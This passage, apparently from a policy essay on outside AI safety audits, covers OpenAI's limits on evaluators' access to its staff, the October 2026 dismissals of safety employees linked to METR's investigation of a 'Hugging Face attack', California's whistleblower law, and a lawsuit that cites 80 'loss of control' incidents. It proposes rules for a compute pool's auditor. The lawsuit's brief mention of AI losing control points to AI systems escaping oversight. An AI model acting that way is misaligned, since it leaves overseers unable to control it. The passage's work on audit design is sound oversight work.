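1 − (170 × 169 × 168 × 167) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 48%

If each of the four would tell the truth only half the time, the chance of hearing about the diversion falls to about 27%. If the company picks the 30, the chance may be zero.

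OpenAI decides which of its staff Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee therefore could not report a problem to Apollo in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, also told NPR that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

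OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects these relationships to deepen. Some caution is reasonable, because an engineer in an open-ended conversation could reveal a training method worth far more than anything in the report, and an evaluator who works for several developers might unintentionally pass it to a rival.

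OpenAI also bars Apollo from publishing what an employee says in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Suppose a pool had the same rule, and a member's engineer told the auditor that July's largest safety run had really trained a product. The member could decline to confirm it, and the logs that might prove it would belong to the member. The other members would learn only that the member had not confirmed something. The agreement could treat the missing confirmation like an "unverified" export check, which stays on the record until the member clears it up.

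### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators. The stated reason, according to thezvi, was that the three had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety.

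The three have since criticised the evaluator programme. Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", according to NPR. Mikita Balesni wrote that in the week he left, he watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them far more. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, says the company is giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

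It is unclear from the public record whether the dismissals were justified. A company may fairly dismiss someone who gives away secrets that an evaluator did not need. Former employees have reasons to think badly of the company that fired them, and OpenAI has reasons to describe a disclosure as improper. thezvi points out that, either way, staff who saw what happened may now tell evaluators less. An engineer who cannot tell which answers are safe will probably give short ones.

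The members of a pool could reduce that uncertainty by writing down what staff may tell the auditor. The list might include which jobs ran on pooled chips, who requested each job and why, but exclude model designs and release dates. Any employee could then discuss the listed topics with the auditor without asking a manager. If a member wanted to dismiss someone for talking to the auditor, the agreement could require it to first show an outside arbitrator that the person had disclosed something not on the list.

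Staff could also approach the auditor through the protected channel suggested earlier. In the example with four knowing employees, suppose each has only a 10% chance of using it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 34% (1 − 0.9⁴), higher than the 27% from 30 random interviews. They may not decide independently, since one dismissal could frighten all four into silence. But the channel costs little and stays open between audits.

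California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the public or a breach of the act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. As passed in 2025, the act protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people with authority inside the company, but not reports to an auditor appointed by a group of rivals. An engineer who reported that chips meant for safety work were being used to train a product might also struggle to show a danger to the public. The act requires the largest developers to publish how they use outside assessors, but does not itself require an audit.

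California can also sue a company directly. In November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and what he called a wider "loss of control", citing 80 incidents, according to ITPro. A court can order a company to hand over documents and make its employees testify under oath, which none of the evaluators can do. A pool could partly make up for this with a contract clause that sends disputes about access to an arbitrator within days and lets the arbitrator suspend a member's use of the pool until it complies.
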